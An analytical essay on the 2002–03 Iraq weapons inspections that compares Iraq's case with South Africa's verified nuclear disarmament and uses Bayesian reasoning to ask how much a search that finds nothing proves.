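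The evidence that Iraq was still hiding things in 2003 was more mixed. The White House said that Iraqi officials tipped off sites before inspections, but Blix reported on 14 February that he had seen no convincing evidence in any case that Iraq knew inspectors were coming. Powell showed satellite photographs of trucks at a munitions depot as a sign that Iraq had cleaned it up before inspectors came. Blix answered that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement "could just as easily have been a routine activity". But Blix himself had said in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, a statement Powell quoted.

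The best nuclear example was a cache of documents that inspectors found at a scientist's home on 16 January, after a tip from an intelligence agency. The White House called it significant. In its 27 January report to the Council, the IAEA (2003) said that most of the 2,000 pages concerned laser physics or laser enrichment of uranium, and that on a first reading they added little of importance to what it knew about the old program. Still, the find showed that relevant papers could be in private houses, and the agency urged Iraq to look for more.

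Iraq's size mainly made small, mobile things hard to find. In mid-February 2003 there were about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors in the country and 15 from the IAEA, fewer than the few hundred Wolfowitz had cited, and they had little hope of finding a particular truck without a tip. Enrichment plants are harder to hide. Wolfowitz's nuclear example of hiding equipment was from 1991, when Iraq drove calutrons, large machines that enrich uranium with magnets, out of the back of a base as inspectors arrived at the front. Iraq needed tank transporters to move them, and the inspectors still found out. The argument about the country's size was stronger for bomb design, which the IAEA had not finished investigating.

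Inspectors might miss a weapon because searching is difficult, but that difficulty is no reason to think that one exists.

The premise with the least support in the nuclear field was that material remained unaccounted for. In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel of experts led by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to review what the inspectors had achieved. The Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) assessed the four fields separately, and its findings differed sharply between them.

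| Field | What inspectors had achieved | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Removed all weapon-usable material; found no sign of weapons or of a practical ability to make the material | Some missing technical documents, the extent of foreign help, and whether Iraq had abandoned the program |
| Missiles | Accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles of banned range | 50 conventional warheads, 7 Iraqi-made missiles and some propellant |
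| Chemical | Disposed of over 88,000 munitions and over 600 tonnes of agent | 550 mustard gas shells, 500 aerial bombs, and the work on the nerve agent VX |
| Biological | Destroyed the main declared factory | UNSCOM had not accepted Iraq's declaration as a full account |

Some of the chemical, biological and missile gaps concerned physical objects that Iraq said it had lost or destroyed without good records. The nuclear gaps were in what inspectors knew about the past. The IAEA told the Security Council in January 2003 that no major nuclear disarmament questions remained open when its inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

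Iraq's nuclear material had been accounted for as of 1998, and hardly anyone had checked since. That gap was a good reason to inspect again, and it left Iraq with four years to explain. But there was no missing stock of plutonium or highly enriched uranium for Iraq to produce or explain, as there was with mustard gas shells.

### One file or four

US officials usually spoke of weapons of mass destruction as a single subject, on which Iraq either had or had not told the full truth. This was partly justified, since resolution 1441 asked for one declaration covering everything. The White House listed eight gaps in Iraq's declaration, only one of them nuclear, and described that one in a single line: "The Declaration ignores efforts to procure uranium from abroad." If Iraq had made no such efforts, a truthful declaration would also have omitted them. Negroponte asked Iraq ten questions on 27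 January. One was about attempts to buy and enrich uranium, another was partly about the scientist's papers, and the rest concerned chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them.

Wolfowitz conflated the nuclear and biological files more directly when he said that UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq had not accounted for anthrax, other biological agents "and nuclear-related items". But UNSCOM's published final accounting of January 1999 has annexes on the status of Iraq's missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and none on its nuclear program. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear file, and it had reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

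Later in the speech he listed quantities of ricin, botulinum toxin and anthrax, said that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and added that "Saddam's nuclear scientists are still hard at work". He gave no separate evidence for the nuclear claim, and a listener who had just heard about thousands of liters of anthrax would probably not have asked for any.

Some of this reasoning from one weapons program to another was fair. The same government ran them all, and a government that lies about anthrax is more likely to lie about centrifuges, so distrust can carry over from the biological file to the nuclear one. But each gap in the accounts needs its own evidence, because nobody can tell from 550 missing mustard gas shells whether any uranium is missing.

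Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador to the UN, deliberately separated the subjects, telling Russian television on 27 January that there were "four dossiers". He said ElBaradei had reported very serious progress on the nuclear one and meant to close it within months. The Russian position had its own bias, since Lavrov said much less about the biological and chemical questions that Blix had called unresolved.

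Powell gave the nuclear program its own section on 5 February and relied less on the burden of proof there. He argued that Iraq already had two of the three things it needed for a bomb, a team of scientists and a design, and was trying to get the third, fissile material. His evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy tubes, magnets and machines for balancing centrifuge rotors. These were positive claims that inspectors could check, and by 7 March the IAEA had found other explanations for the tubes and the magnets it had examined.

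Powell opened the nuclear section of his speech by saying there was "no indication" that Saddam Hussein had "ever abandoned his nuclear weapons program". ElBaradei had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted the program, and both statements could be true. Powell's claim had a basis in the IAEA's reports, since the agency had never established that Iraq had given up the program for good. But the agency had dismantled the program by 1998 and was unsure whether Iraq meant to restart it. Powell used that doubt to suggest that the program had never stopped.

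### Whether incomplete cooperation was itself a breach

The legal duty to declare and cooperate was the firmest of the four premises, and nobody on the Council denied it. The dispute was over what happened if Iraq fell short. Paragraph 4 of resolution 1441 defined a breach as a false or incomplete declaration "and" a failure to cooperate. This could mean that Iraq was in breach only if it did both, or that either was a breach by itself.

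The US Department of Justice took the second view in a legal opinion for the vice president's counsel. It concluded that false statements or omissions "by themselves" were a material breach. The opinion is dated 7 December 2002, the day Iraq handed over its declaration.

By late January it mattered less whether a further material breach required both a false declaration and a failure to cooperate, because the United States and Britain held that Iraq was guilty of both. Negroponte called the declaration and cooperation two tests and said Iraq had failed them. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said the same a day later. Powell told the Council that the declaration had been designed as "an early test" and that Iraq's further breach was "irrefutable and undeniable".

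Other Council members denied that Washington could decide whether Iraq had complied. When the Council adopted Resolution 1441, China and Russia stressed that only UNMOVIC and the IAEA had the authority to report violations, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The United States' *U.S. Explanation of Vote* said that a member state could report one too. Jean-David Levitte (2002), in *Explanation of Vote on Resolution 1441*, said that France had insisted on two stages so that the Council would keep control throughout. In December, UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reported Lavrov's view that the Council as a whole, not its individual members, should judge Iraq's declaration on the basis of the inspectors' reports.

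The inspectors' reports did not settle the dispute over Iraq's compliance. Blix distinguished cooperation on process, such as prompt access to sites, from cooperation on substance, such as evidence that answered the open questions. Iraq was cooperating on process but mostly not on substance, which fell short of the requirement to "cooperate fully". France, Germany and China saw this as a reason to press Iraq harder and give the inspectors more time.

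If incomplete cooperation was a breach in itself, the United States did not need to show that Iraq had any weapons, and it did not matter legally that the inspectors had found none. In its explanation of vote, however, the United States linked cooperation to disarmament by saying that any non-compliance "would tell us that Iraq has no intention of disarming". Powell also justified urgency by "the gravity of the threat" from Iraq's weapons. That threat depended on Iraq having weapons, which a breach of its duty to cooperate did not establish.

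## Whether a state can prove it has disarmed

Iraq replied that it had nothing left to show. On 7 March 2003 its UN ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, told the Security Council that Iraq had decided in 1991 to give up its banned weapons, and that it had either declared all of them or destroyed them itself. He said the Council's repeated requests all concerned the details of that destruction. The Iraq Inquiry quotes him as adding, "It is for the accusers to prove otherwise, if they possess any evidence." A month earlier he had told the Council that Iraq was totally free of such weapons and that nobody could tell whether Powell's recordings were genuine, according to UN News' *Refuting US charges in Security Council, Iraq reaffirms commitment to UN inspections*.

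This was wrong about the burden of proof, because Iraq had accepted resolution 687, which put the burden on Iraq. A better objection is that a disarmed Iraq may have had no way to prove it was disarmed. If so, its failure to prove it was not evidence that it still had weapons.

### Accounting for weapons that are gone

Iraq's difficulty in proving it had disarmed went back to 1991. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that after inspectors caught Iraq lying, Saddam Hussein decided to destroy the remaining weapons in secret and without documentation. Iraq then said it had none and challenged the inspectors to prove it wrong.

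To show that it had no bombs left, Iraq had to establish how many it had made, used and destroyed. An error in any of these figures would carry over into the calculated number of bombs left.

In early 2003 Iraq made a serious attempt to establish what it had destroyed. At Al Aziziyah, a range about 100 kilometers southwest of Baghdad, it dug up a pit where it said it had destroyed R-400 aerial bombs filled with biological agents, according to UN News' *UN inspectors resume destroying Iraqi mustard shells, visit biological arms site* (2003). The site had previously seemed too dangerous to investigate fully. By 7 March the diggers had found eight complete bombs, two of them intact and full of liquid, and fragments of others. UNMOVIC's inspectors took samples from the bombs (UN News, 2003).

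Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council that in the best case, excavating a site where Iraq had destroyed bombs would show how many it had destroyed there. Inspectors would still have to find out how many it had made. Suppose Iraq had declared 100 bombs and inspectors found the remains of exactly 100 in the pit. The count would match the declaration even if Iraq had secretly made 120 and kept the other 20.

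It was even harder for Iraq to prove that it had destroyed its anthrax. Iraq proposed using advanced technology to measure how much had gone into the ground at a dump site, and suggested a similar method for a chemical used to make VX. Blix said that even if the measurement worked, the result would be "open to interpretation", and that inspectors would still need to know how much anthrax Iraq had produced. Three weeks earlier, according to the Iraq Inquiry, he had told the Council that documents and testimony from the staff involved still seemed necessary. He accepted that such evidence "may not be easy" for Iraq to provide, but said it was not the inspectors' task to find it.

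Blix suspected that Iraq had more records than it admitted. Iraq had just given UNMOVIC the names of many people who took part in the 1991 destruction, and he reasoned that a government able to name them must also have records of what they destroyed. His inference was reasonable, but officials can list former colleagues from memory and are much less likely to remember quantities. If Helfont is right that Iraq kept no documentation, Blix was asking for records that did not exist.

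The dig was still useful because it found the bombs where Iraq had said they would be. This made Iraq's claim that it had secretly destroyed weapons easier to believe, even though the find was not enough to account for all of them.

The same problem arose on a smaller scale in the nuclear inspections. HMX is a high explosive suitable for an implosion bomb, the type Iraq had been designing, in which an explosion squeezes a core of nuclear material. When inspectors left in December 1998, the IAEA had 228 tonnes of Iraq's HMX under seal. Iraq later declared that it had moved 32 tonnes elsewhere for civilian use and that munitions factories had used 46 kilograms for research. Inspectors checked and resealed the remaining 196 tonnes or so. For the rest, they reviewed the records, inspected the sites where Iraq said it had used the HMX, and confirmed from samples that HMX had been at the declared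 storage sites. They saw no indication of any other use, but the agency had "no technical method of verifying, quantitatively" that Iraq had exploded the amount it declared.

Iraq had declared its HMX, a high explosive, kept the papers and opened the sites, which is about as much as an inspected state can do. It still could not prove what had happened to 32 tonnes of it, because the quantity of an explosive can't be measured after it has been detonated. The remaining doubt was probably tolerable, since HMX alone does not make a nuclear weapon and the IAEA could also look for the uranium and workshops that Iraq would have needed.

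### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq also withheld information it could have disclosed, which missing records do not explain. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders faced two bad options from 1991 to 2003. They wanted the sanctions lifted, but new revelations about their weapons made that unlikely, and continued denial prevented it.

*Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes a nuclear example from the historian Gudrun Harrer's book on the inspections. Iraq had a filament-winding machine, a type of equipment that can make carbon-fiber centrifuge rotors, and the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it. Admitting to it would only have made them ask what else Iraq had left out. A late admission like this leaves one fewer undeclared item, but it also gives inspectors reason to think there are more than they had assumed.

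Harrer blames Iraq's early habit of admitting little beyond what inspectors would have discovered anyway. Helfont puts more of the blame on American and UN officials. He writes that they responded to each admission by pressing harder, so Iraq learned that cooperation brought punishment and eventually stopped cooperating. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

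By the winter of 2002–03, admitting past deception had become more dangerous for Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer argues, in the summary of a talk based on Iraqi records, that any new admission would have strengthened the case for war. She also found that the leadership had far more trouble getting its subordinates to cooperate than outsiders recognized at the time. An official who dodged a question that winter may have been following old orders or protecting himself when his government wanted him to answer.

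Saddam also had a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with weapons. Inspectors wanted a full account of Iraq's old deception. Helfont cites the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who argues that Iraq could not give one without opening the Special Security Organization to them. This agency had hidden weapons after the Gulf War, but its main job was to protect Saddam from coups. By the mid-1990s the United States had attempted a coup, and its intelligence agencies had penetrated the inspections. The CIA concluded in a 2006 review that its analysts had taken Saddam's refusal as a sign that he had something to hide.

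Iraq had largely created this dilemma itself. It denied for four years that it had any biological weapons program, and when it finally admitted to one, UNSCOM found its declarations too poor even to serve as a baseline, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors might well have believed a complete account in April 1991, before they had caught Iraq lying about its weapons, but Iraq did not offer one.

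A competing explanation, which puts more of the responsibility on Saddam, is that he deliberately left some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. George Piro, his FBI interrogator, concluded this after the captured Saddam let slip that he had feared an Iranian invasion. If Piro was right, Iraq chose not to prove as much as it could have.

Helfont rejects this. Historians have found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records, and the Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later backed away from it. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told the leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". Helfont is also arguing from an absence of evidence, but one would expect such a strategy to come up in the leadership's private discussions.

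### When every answer counts as guilt

On 5 February Powell played the Council intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived. He took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding existing weapons programs. According to Helfont, Iraqi records later showed that the officials were worried about residue from a program that had ended long before. They had some reason to worry. Kelley recalls that contamination at the IAEA caused false positives in several samples from Iraq, which led to false accusations.

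Destroying weapons in front of inspectors did not clear Iraq either. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missiles and insisted that they were legal. A panel of experts found that their range was longer than allowed, and Iraq began to destroy them under UNMOVIC's supervision. Blix called this "a substantial measure of disarmament" and said that "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." Three days later Jack Straw told the House of Commons that it was "only the tip of the iceberg". Straw had a point, since Iraq had been wrong about the missiles' legality.

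Officials were thus treating very different kinds of behavior as signs of guilt. They took a refusal to open a site as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons there, an empty site as evidence that Iraq had cleaned it, and anything Iraq gave up as evidence that it had more.

Evidence cannot support the same conclusion whatever happens. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Iraq is armed. She thinks Iraq is equally likely to refuse or allow an inspection, and a refusal would raise her estimate to 90 percent. Permission must then lower it to 50 percent, because her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to reach afterwards. If she would be at 90 percent after either decision, she should be at 90 percent already, and she has nothing to learn from Iraq's choice.

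Wolfowitz had said that openness like South Africa's would persuade him, so in principle Iraq could pass the US test. US officials could consistently count refusals, empty sites and grudging admissions against Iraq, as long as they would have counted full openness in its favor. But Iraq's lack of openness was evidence of weapons only to the extent that a disarmed Iraq would have been more open. A disarmed Iraq with no records of what it had destroyed, and with a leader afraid of a coup, might easily have failed the test in much the same way.

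### How South Africa did it

The United States answered this objection by saying that South Africa had proved its disarmament. Iraq disputed the comparison in a letter to the UN replying to Powell, which ReliefWeb republished. It said that Blix had been contrasting a country that gave up its weapons voluntarily with one on which the Council had imposed disarmament.

South Africa built six simple nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. It dismantled them in 1990 and 1991 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and installations, which included a large stock of highly enriched uranium but did not mention weapons. Stumpf (1995), a senior figure in the state's Atomic Energy Corporation who had chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling, argues that South Africa had no duty to mention them,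 because the treaty's obligations apply only from the day a state joins. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

The inspectors had a great advantage because they were looking for uranium, which they can still weigh after a bomb core is melted down. They can also calculate how much uranium there should be, using the same kind of accounting that the IAEA used at Al Jesira. An enrichment plant splits uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste, and its records must show that the two together contain as much uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible, as the uranium that went in.

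The most important plant was the pilot plant that had produced the uranium for the weapons. South Africa offered the plant's operating records, and the inspectors asked for more, including its accounts and electricity consumption. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) notes that agency rules required states to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed". The IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos later wrote that the work had depended on wide cooperation from South Africa, including access to these archives and to disused plants.

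In September 1992 the team reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 figures for the pilot plant and for a larger plant that made fuel for power reactors. It thought poor accounting might be the cause. According to Stumpf, the pilot plant's waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did. Because the waste was worth so little, nobody had mixed it evenly or analyzed it with much precision. If the waste held four times as much uranium-235 as the product, a 5 percent error in measuring the waste would equal 20 percent of the uranium-235 in the product, which could easily be enough for a bomb.

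Team members made four more visits and re-examined particular periods when the plant was running or shut down. They also tried a different method, using the operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made in its lifetime. They had to allow for chemical losses specific to the process and for long interruptions. After an accident in August 1979, for example, the plant produced no highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

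In September 1993, the IAEA reported in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts the pilot plant could have produced were "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". By Stumpf's count, reaching this conclusion took 21 months. The agency published no figure for the remaining discrepancy and had not yet resolved the one at the larger plant, to which it had given lower priority.

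### What South Africa held back

South Africa was less open than its later reputation suggests. President de Klerk did not disclose the weapons program until 24 March 1993, 16 months after inspectors arrived. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy the program's documents, and they finished the day before he spoke.

In 1992 the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The team reported no evidence of a nuclear test there, which was accurate because South Africa had abandoned the site without conducting one. But South Africa had sunk two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s, and according to Stumpf, it built a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. This was presumably the building the inspectors visited.

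Stumpf told the Institute for Science and International Security that South Africa had kept silent partly because the government feared an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. South Africa therefore faced a mild form of the cheater's dilemma too, although the inspectors there suspected a weapons program soon after they arrived.

After the disclosure, South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, under a policy Stumpf described as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". But Kelley, who did the weapons assessment, writes that the two sides had agreed to leave out foreign suppliers and military delivery systems. He considers this reasonable and says it did not hinder the work.

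The inspectors audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium between the enrichment plant and the weapons factory, and concluded that the factory had returned all of it. They had less evidence about the weapons' other parts. The dismantling records were short handwritten lists, and there were none for the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration. The inspectors compared the numbers on surviving parts with the factory's logbooks and found them consistent. They found "no indication to suggest" that any sensitive components remained in usable form.

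The team then asked South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive parts and drawings. It also asked South Africa to keep the archive for three months in case of further questions, then destroy it. Documents that help prove a country has disarmed can also help someone else build a bomb.

The IAEA took much longer to reach its broader conclusion, which covers undeclared as well as declared material. South Africa accepted stronger inspection rights in 2002, and the IAEA first reached that conclusion for the country in its statement for 2010, as Olli Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

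### What carried over to Iraq

Both states had secretly destroyed records, including most of South Africa's weapons papers. But South Africa had kept the operating history of the plant that made the uranium, so inspectors could estimate how much it had produced without relying on its word. Iraq's main gap in the chemical and biological fields was in production records of this kind. Digging at Al Aziziyah could not make up for the lack of a reliable figure for how many bombs Iraq had filled.

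South Africa also had far more to gain from openness than Saddam did. The military threat on its borders had faded, apartheid was ending, and the government expected membership of the treaty to help end the country's international isolation. For Saddam, openness meant exposing his bodyguards to a government that wanted to overthrow him, with little prospect that the sanctions would end. Yet Stumpf complained that even South Africa had come under a lot of unnecessary pressure during the investigation, which might have derailed it in other circumstances.

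South Africa's case partly supports Wolfowitz's claim that inspectors could confirm the disarmament of a cooperative country fairly quickly. Kelley says that within six months it was clear what had happened to the weapons and their uranium. His assessment of the weapons program took about 30 working days in the field, compared with roughly 3,000 for the nuclear inspections in Iraq between 1991 and 1995. But accounting for the enriched uranium took 21 months, even with a willing government, and Iraq's last inspections lasted less than four months.

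Inspectors and governments also trusted South Africa more, which affected how they treated awkward findings. When inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a South African firing site, they traced it to contamination in a workshop and did not pursue it further. South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under ordinary safeguards, whereas the IAEA removed such material from Iraq. Many of the same inspectors worked in both countries, so differences in personnel do not explain the different treatment. South Africa earned some of the trust, since its declarations about its weapons held up wherever the team could test them. But it had also been forgiven for 16 months of silence, and the Council probably would not have forgiven Iraq for putting a shed over a test shaft.

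The South African case shows that a state can prove to inspectors' satisfaction that it has disarmed. South Africa did so by proving a positive claim, that the uranium in its stores matched what a known plant could have made, and inspectors then saw little reason to believe it had hidden weapons. By that standard, Iraq's nuclear case was fairly strong in 1998, because inspectors had accounted for its known weapon-usable material. But Iraq could not prove in the same way that it had started nothing new over the next four years, because there was no known plant whose records it could show inspectors.

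South Africa had not proved that it had no second plant, either. The IAEA wrote in 1993 only that it was "not in possession of any information suggesting the existence of any undeclared facilities". It had written almost the same sentence in September 1992, six months before de Klerk revealed a weapons factory about 15 kilometers from the main nuclear site. The factory no longer held nuclear material, so South Africa had not been obliged to declare it, and the IAEA's sentence was correct both times. In 1993 the agency planned to address the remaining doubt by using South Africa's standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old program and requesting access to other sites case by case.

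## How much a search that finds nothing proves

The IAEA's reports of no evidence were accurate, but how far they should have lowered anyone's estimate that Iraq had a nuclear weapons program depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. A search with a better chance gives stronger evidence of absence. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true only of a search that had no chance of finding the program.

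### Rumsfeld and the unknown unknowns

After a meeting of NATO ministers in Brussels on 6 June 2002, a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US secretary of defense, why he thought the situation with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction was worse than the facts showed. According to the transcript, *Press Conference* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that people who read intelligence every day come to treat it as a complete picture. He said he had gone back over the intelligence on important countries and found that governments had missed some significant events for two, four or six years, and a few for as long as 13. There were known unknowns, he said, but also "things we don't know we don't know". He said another way to put this was that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

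His evidence was about detection probability, the chance that a search would find something that was there. If intelligence services can take a decade to notice a major event, their failure to find a weapons program proves little. This was a fair warning about Iraq in June 2002, when inspectors had done almost nothing there for more than three years. It applies much less when inspectors can enter the buildings.

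At the ministers' meeting, Rumsfeld (2002) also argued that absolute proof could not be a precondition for action. That claim is about the standard of proof, and it could be right even if the saying is wrong.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

Suppose 500 of 1,000 countries have a secret nuclear weapons program, and inspectors search all 1,000. If a search detects an existing program 90 percent of the time, the inspectors find 450 programs and miss 50. They also find nothing in the 500 countries without a program, so they find nothing in 550 countries, 50 of which have one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a country has a program is therefore 50 in 550, or about 9 percent.

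Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any starting figures. Call the prior probability of a program P and the detection probability D, and assume for now that inspectors never raise a false alarm. An empty search can happen in two ways. Either there is a program and inspectors missed it, which has probability P(1−D), or there is no program, which has probability 1−P. The probability that remains after an empty search is the share that comes from missed programs:

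P(1−D) / (P(1−D) + 1−P)

The results depend heavily on both inputs, as some invented figures show.

| Prior probability | Detection probability | Probability left after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | about 9% |
| 90% | 90% | about 47% |
| 90% | 50% | about 82% |
| 90% | 99.4% | about 5% |

If a search that would detect nine out of ten weapons programs finds nothing, someone who initially gave a program a 50 percent chance should lower that to about 9 percent. Someone who began at 90 percent should still give it about a 47 percent chance.

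The rule is easier to use with odds. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research in which analysts multiplied their prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the new evidence is under each hypothesis. For an empty search, that ratio is 1−D. Lowering the probability of a program from 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) to 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) means shrinking the odds by a factor of 171, so the search must miss no more than one program in 171, which few searches of a whole country could achieve.

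If D is zero, an empty search does not change the odds, and the saying is right. If D is 10 percent, an empty search is evidence of absence, but so weak that most people would ignore it.

### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks list as a fallacy the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note that this view goes back to John Locke, yet scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. Doctors do the same when an X-ray shows no fracture and they tell the patient that the bone is probably not broken.

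Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, explain the conflict by separating the form of the argument from its strength. They argue that some arguments from ignorance have the same structure as ordinary inductive reasoning, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The lack of a disproof is a weak reason to believe in ghosts, because we wouldn't expect to have one even if ghosts didn't exist. The X-ray argument has much the same form but is stronger, because an X-ray would usually have shown a break. Hahn and her colleagues later reported experimental evidence for this account. Hahn (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, draws on the work on fallacies to argue that Bayesian probability can help explain how strongly reasons support a conclusion.

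Finding no evidence can be informative even when nobody has deliberately searched. A person who has never searched the garden for elephants still has good evidence that there are none. Defenders of the saying sometimes reply that it applies only until somebody looks. On their view, if the FBI investigates a man thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a communist, the result counts for something, whereas a neighbor who has never asked has learned nothing. The formula already accounts for this difference, because the neighbor's detection probability is close to zero.

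The prior is harder to agree on. An analyst can leave it out and compare only how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. If D is 90 percent, an empty search is certain when there is no program and has a 10 percent chance when there is one, so it favors absence by ten to one. Governments that disagree completely about Iraq's intentions could accept that ratio, but it does not tell them how likely a program is, which they need to know before deciding on a war.

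The saying is also easier to defend if "evidence" means objective evidence, based on probabilities that rest on more than opinion. Engineers can test a radiation detector against a known source and measure how often it responds. Nobody had a comparable figure for how often inspectors find a dozen bomb designers in a country of Iraq's size. An official could reasonably have doubted that such a group existed because inspectors hadn't found it, while denying that their failure was objective evidence.

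Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, rejects the probabilistic account more broadly. He describes it as the view that absence of evidence counts when researchers strongly expected to find something. He objects that scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any. He thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A Bayesian can answer that a failed search is slight evidence of absence even when the chance of success was slim, so high expectations are not required. But Brewer's account does fit part of what the IAEA did. When inspectors found no centrifuges, they went on to ask what the tubes and magnets were for, and they learned more from the answers than they would have from another empty building.

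### How many sites to visit

Detection probability is easy to calculate for an idealized country. Suppose it has N sites where a program could be, parts of the program are at d of them, and inspectors visit n sites at random. Suppose too that a visit always exposes whatever is there. Each program site has a chance of 1−n/N of escaping a visit, so the chance that all d escape is roughly (1−n/N)^d. If inspectors will accept a chance β of missing the program entirely, they can set that expression equal to β and solve for the number of visits:

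n = N(1−β^(1/d))

Safeguards inspectors use this approximation when they check stores of nuclear material. In that case, the "sites" are containers, and d is the number of containers a state would have to tamper with to divert a given amount.

Inspectors searching 500 sites for a single hidden workshop must visit 475 of them to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent. If the program is spread over ten of those sites, they need only about 130 visits, because finding any one of the ten is enough. A large program is therefore much easier to detect than a small one, even before allowing for its bigger buildings and heavier use of electricity.

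The IAEA had visited about 148 locations in Iraq by the time inspections stopped. If it had picked them at random from 500 possible sites, it would have had about a 30 percent chance of visiting a single hidden workshop and a 97 percent chance of visiting at least one site in a ten-site program. But inspectors can visit the right building and fail to recognize what they see. If each visit to a program site had only a 50 percent chance of exposing it, the chances of detection would fall to about 15 percent for the workshop and 80 percent for the ten-site program.

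Inspectors in Iraq did not choose sites at random, because evidence about where to look improves the chance of detection. Suppose that satellite images, old files and purchase records point to 50 sites that together have an 80 percent chance of containing the single workshop. Visiting those 50 gives the same 80 percent chance of detection as visiting 400 sites at random. In *DoD News Briefing* on 15 January, Rumsfeld (2003) said inspectors had succeeded in the past by talking to defectors and other knowledgeable people who told them where to look, not by "running around peeking under every rock". He wanted Iraqi scientists taken abroad with their families so that they could speak freely.

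Directed inspection is weak because the 80 percent is an estimate that the inspected government can undermine. If the government can guess which 50 sites look suspicious, it will put the workshop somewhere else, and the true detection probability may then be close to zero. Some unpredictable visits are therefore worth making, even though each is less likely to succeed. Methods that cover many sites at once, such as the IAEA's river sampling and radiation surveys by road, also help if the hidden work releases something they can detect.

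### Successful concealment

Repeating a search helps only if the next search could succeed where the last one failed. Two searches that each have a 50 percent chance of finding a program will together miss it a quarter of the time if their failures are independent. If the program is in a tunnel that neither search team knows about, the second search adds nothing.

This has a large effect on the estimate. To use invented figures again, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has a program hidden beyond the inspectors' reach, a 40 percent chance that it has one that each search would find nine times out of ten, and a 10 percent chance that it has none.

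| Possibility | Before | After one empty search | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program beyond the inspectors' reach | 50% | 78% | 83% |
| Program they can find | 40% | 6% | almost 0% |
| No program | 10% | 16% | 17% |

The overall probability that a program exists starts at 90 percent, drops to 84 percent after one empty search, and then stays near 83 percent however many more searches find nothing, because the searches share a cause of failure. An analyst who ignored that shared cause would treat the searches as independent, each with the first search's 40 percent overall chance of detecting a program, and would wrongly lower the estimate to about 5 percent after ten empty searches.

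The top row of the table also shows why an empty search can look like proof of deception. In the same January briefing, Rumsfeld said the inspectors' failure to find new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation". He added that Iraq had designed its programs to continue under inspection. In the example, an empty search raises the probability of a well-hidden program from 50 to 78 percent. But it lowers the probability that there is any program, because it nearly rules out a findable one.

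So inferring concealment from an empty search is sound only as a conclusion about how well a program is hidden, if there is one. Rumsfeld assumed the weapons existed when he said it was up to Iraq "to show the inspectors where the weapons are". For someone certain that the weapons exist, P is 100 percent, and the formula still gives 100 percent no matter how many searches find nothing.

Rumsfeld also complained about arguments that nothing could disprove. He said that if inspectors had found something, opponents of war would have claimed that inspections were working and needed more time. Some probably would have, but that was an argument about whether to go to war. A discovery would still have raised everyone's estimate of the probability that Iraq was armed.

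Analysts can fall into this pattern without meaning to deceive themselves. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. An analyst who doubts the large country will invade already thinks it is applying extreme pressure. Troop movements fit that theory almost as well as they fit an invasion, so they barely change the odds, though in hindsight they look like an obvious warning. In Iraq's case, analysts could similarly narrow "Iraq has a program" to "Iraq has a program that inspectors cannot find", after which no inspection would count against the claim.

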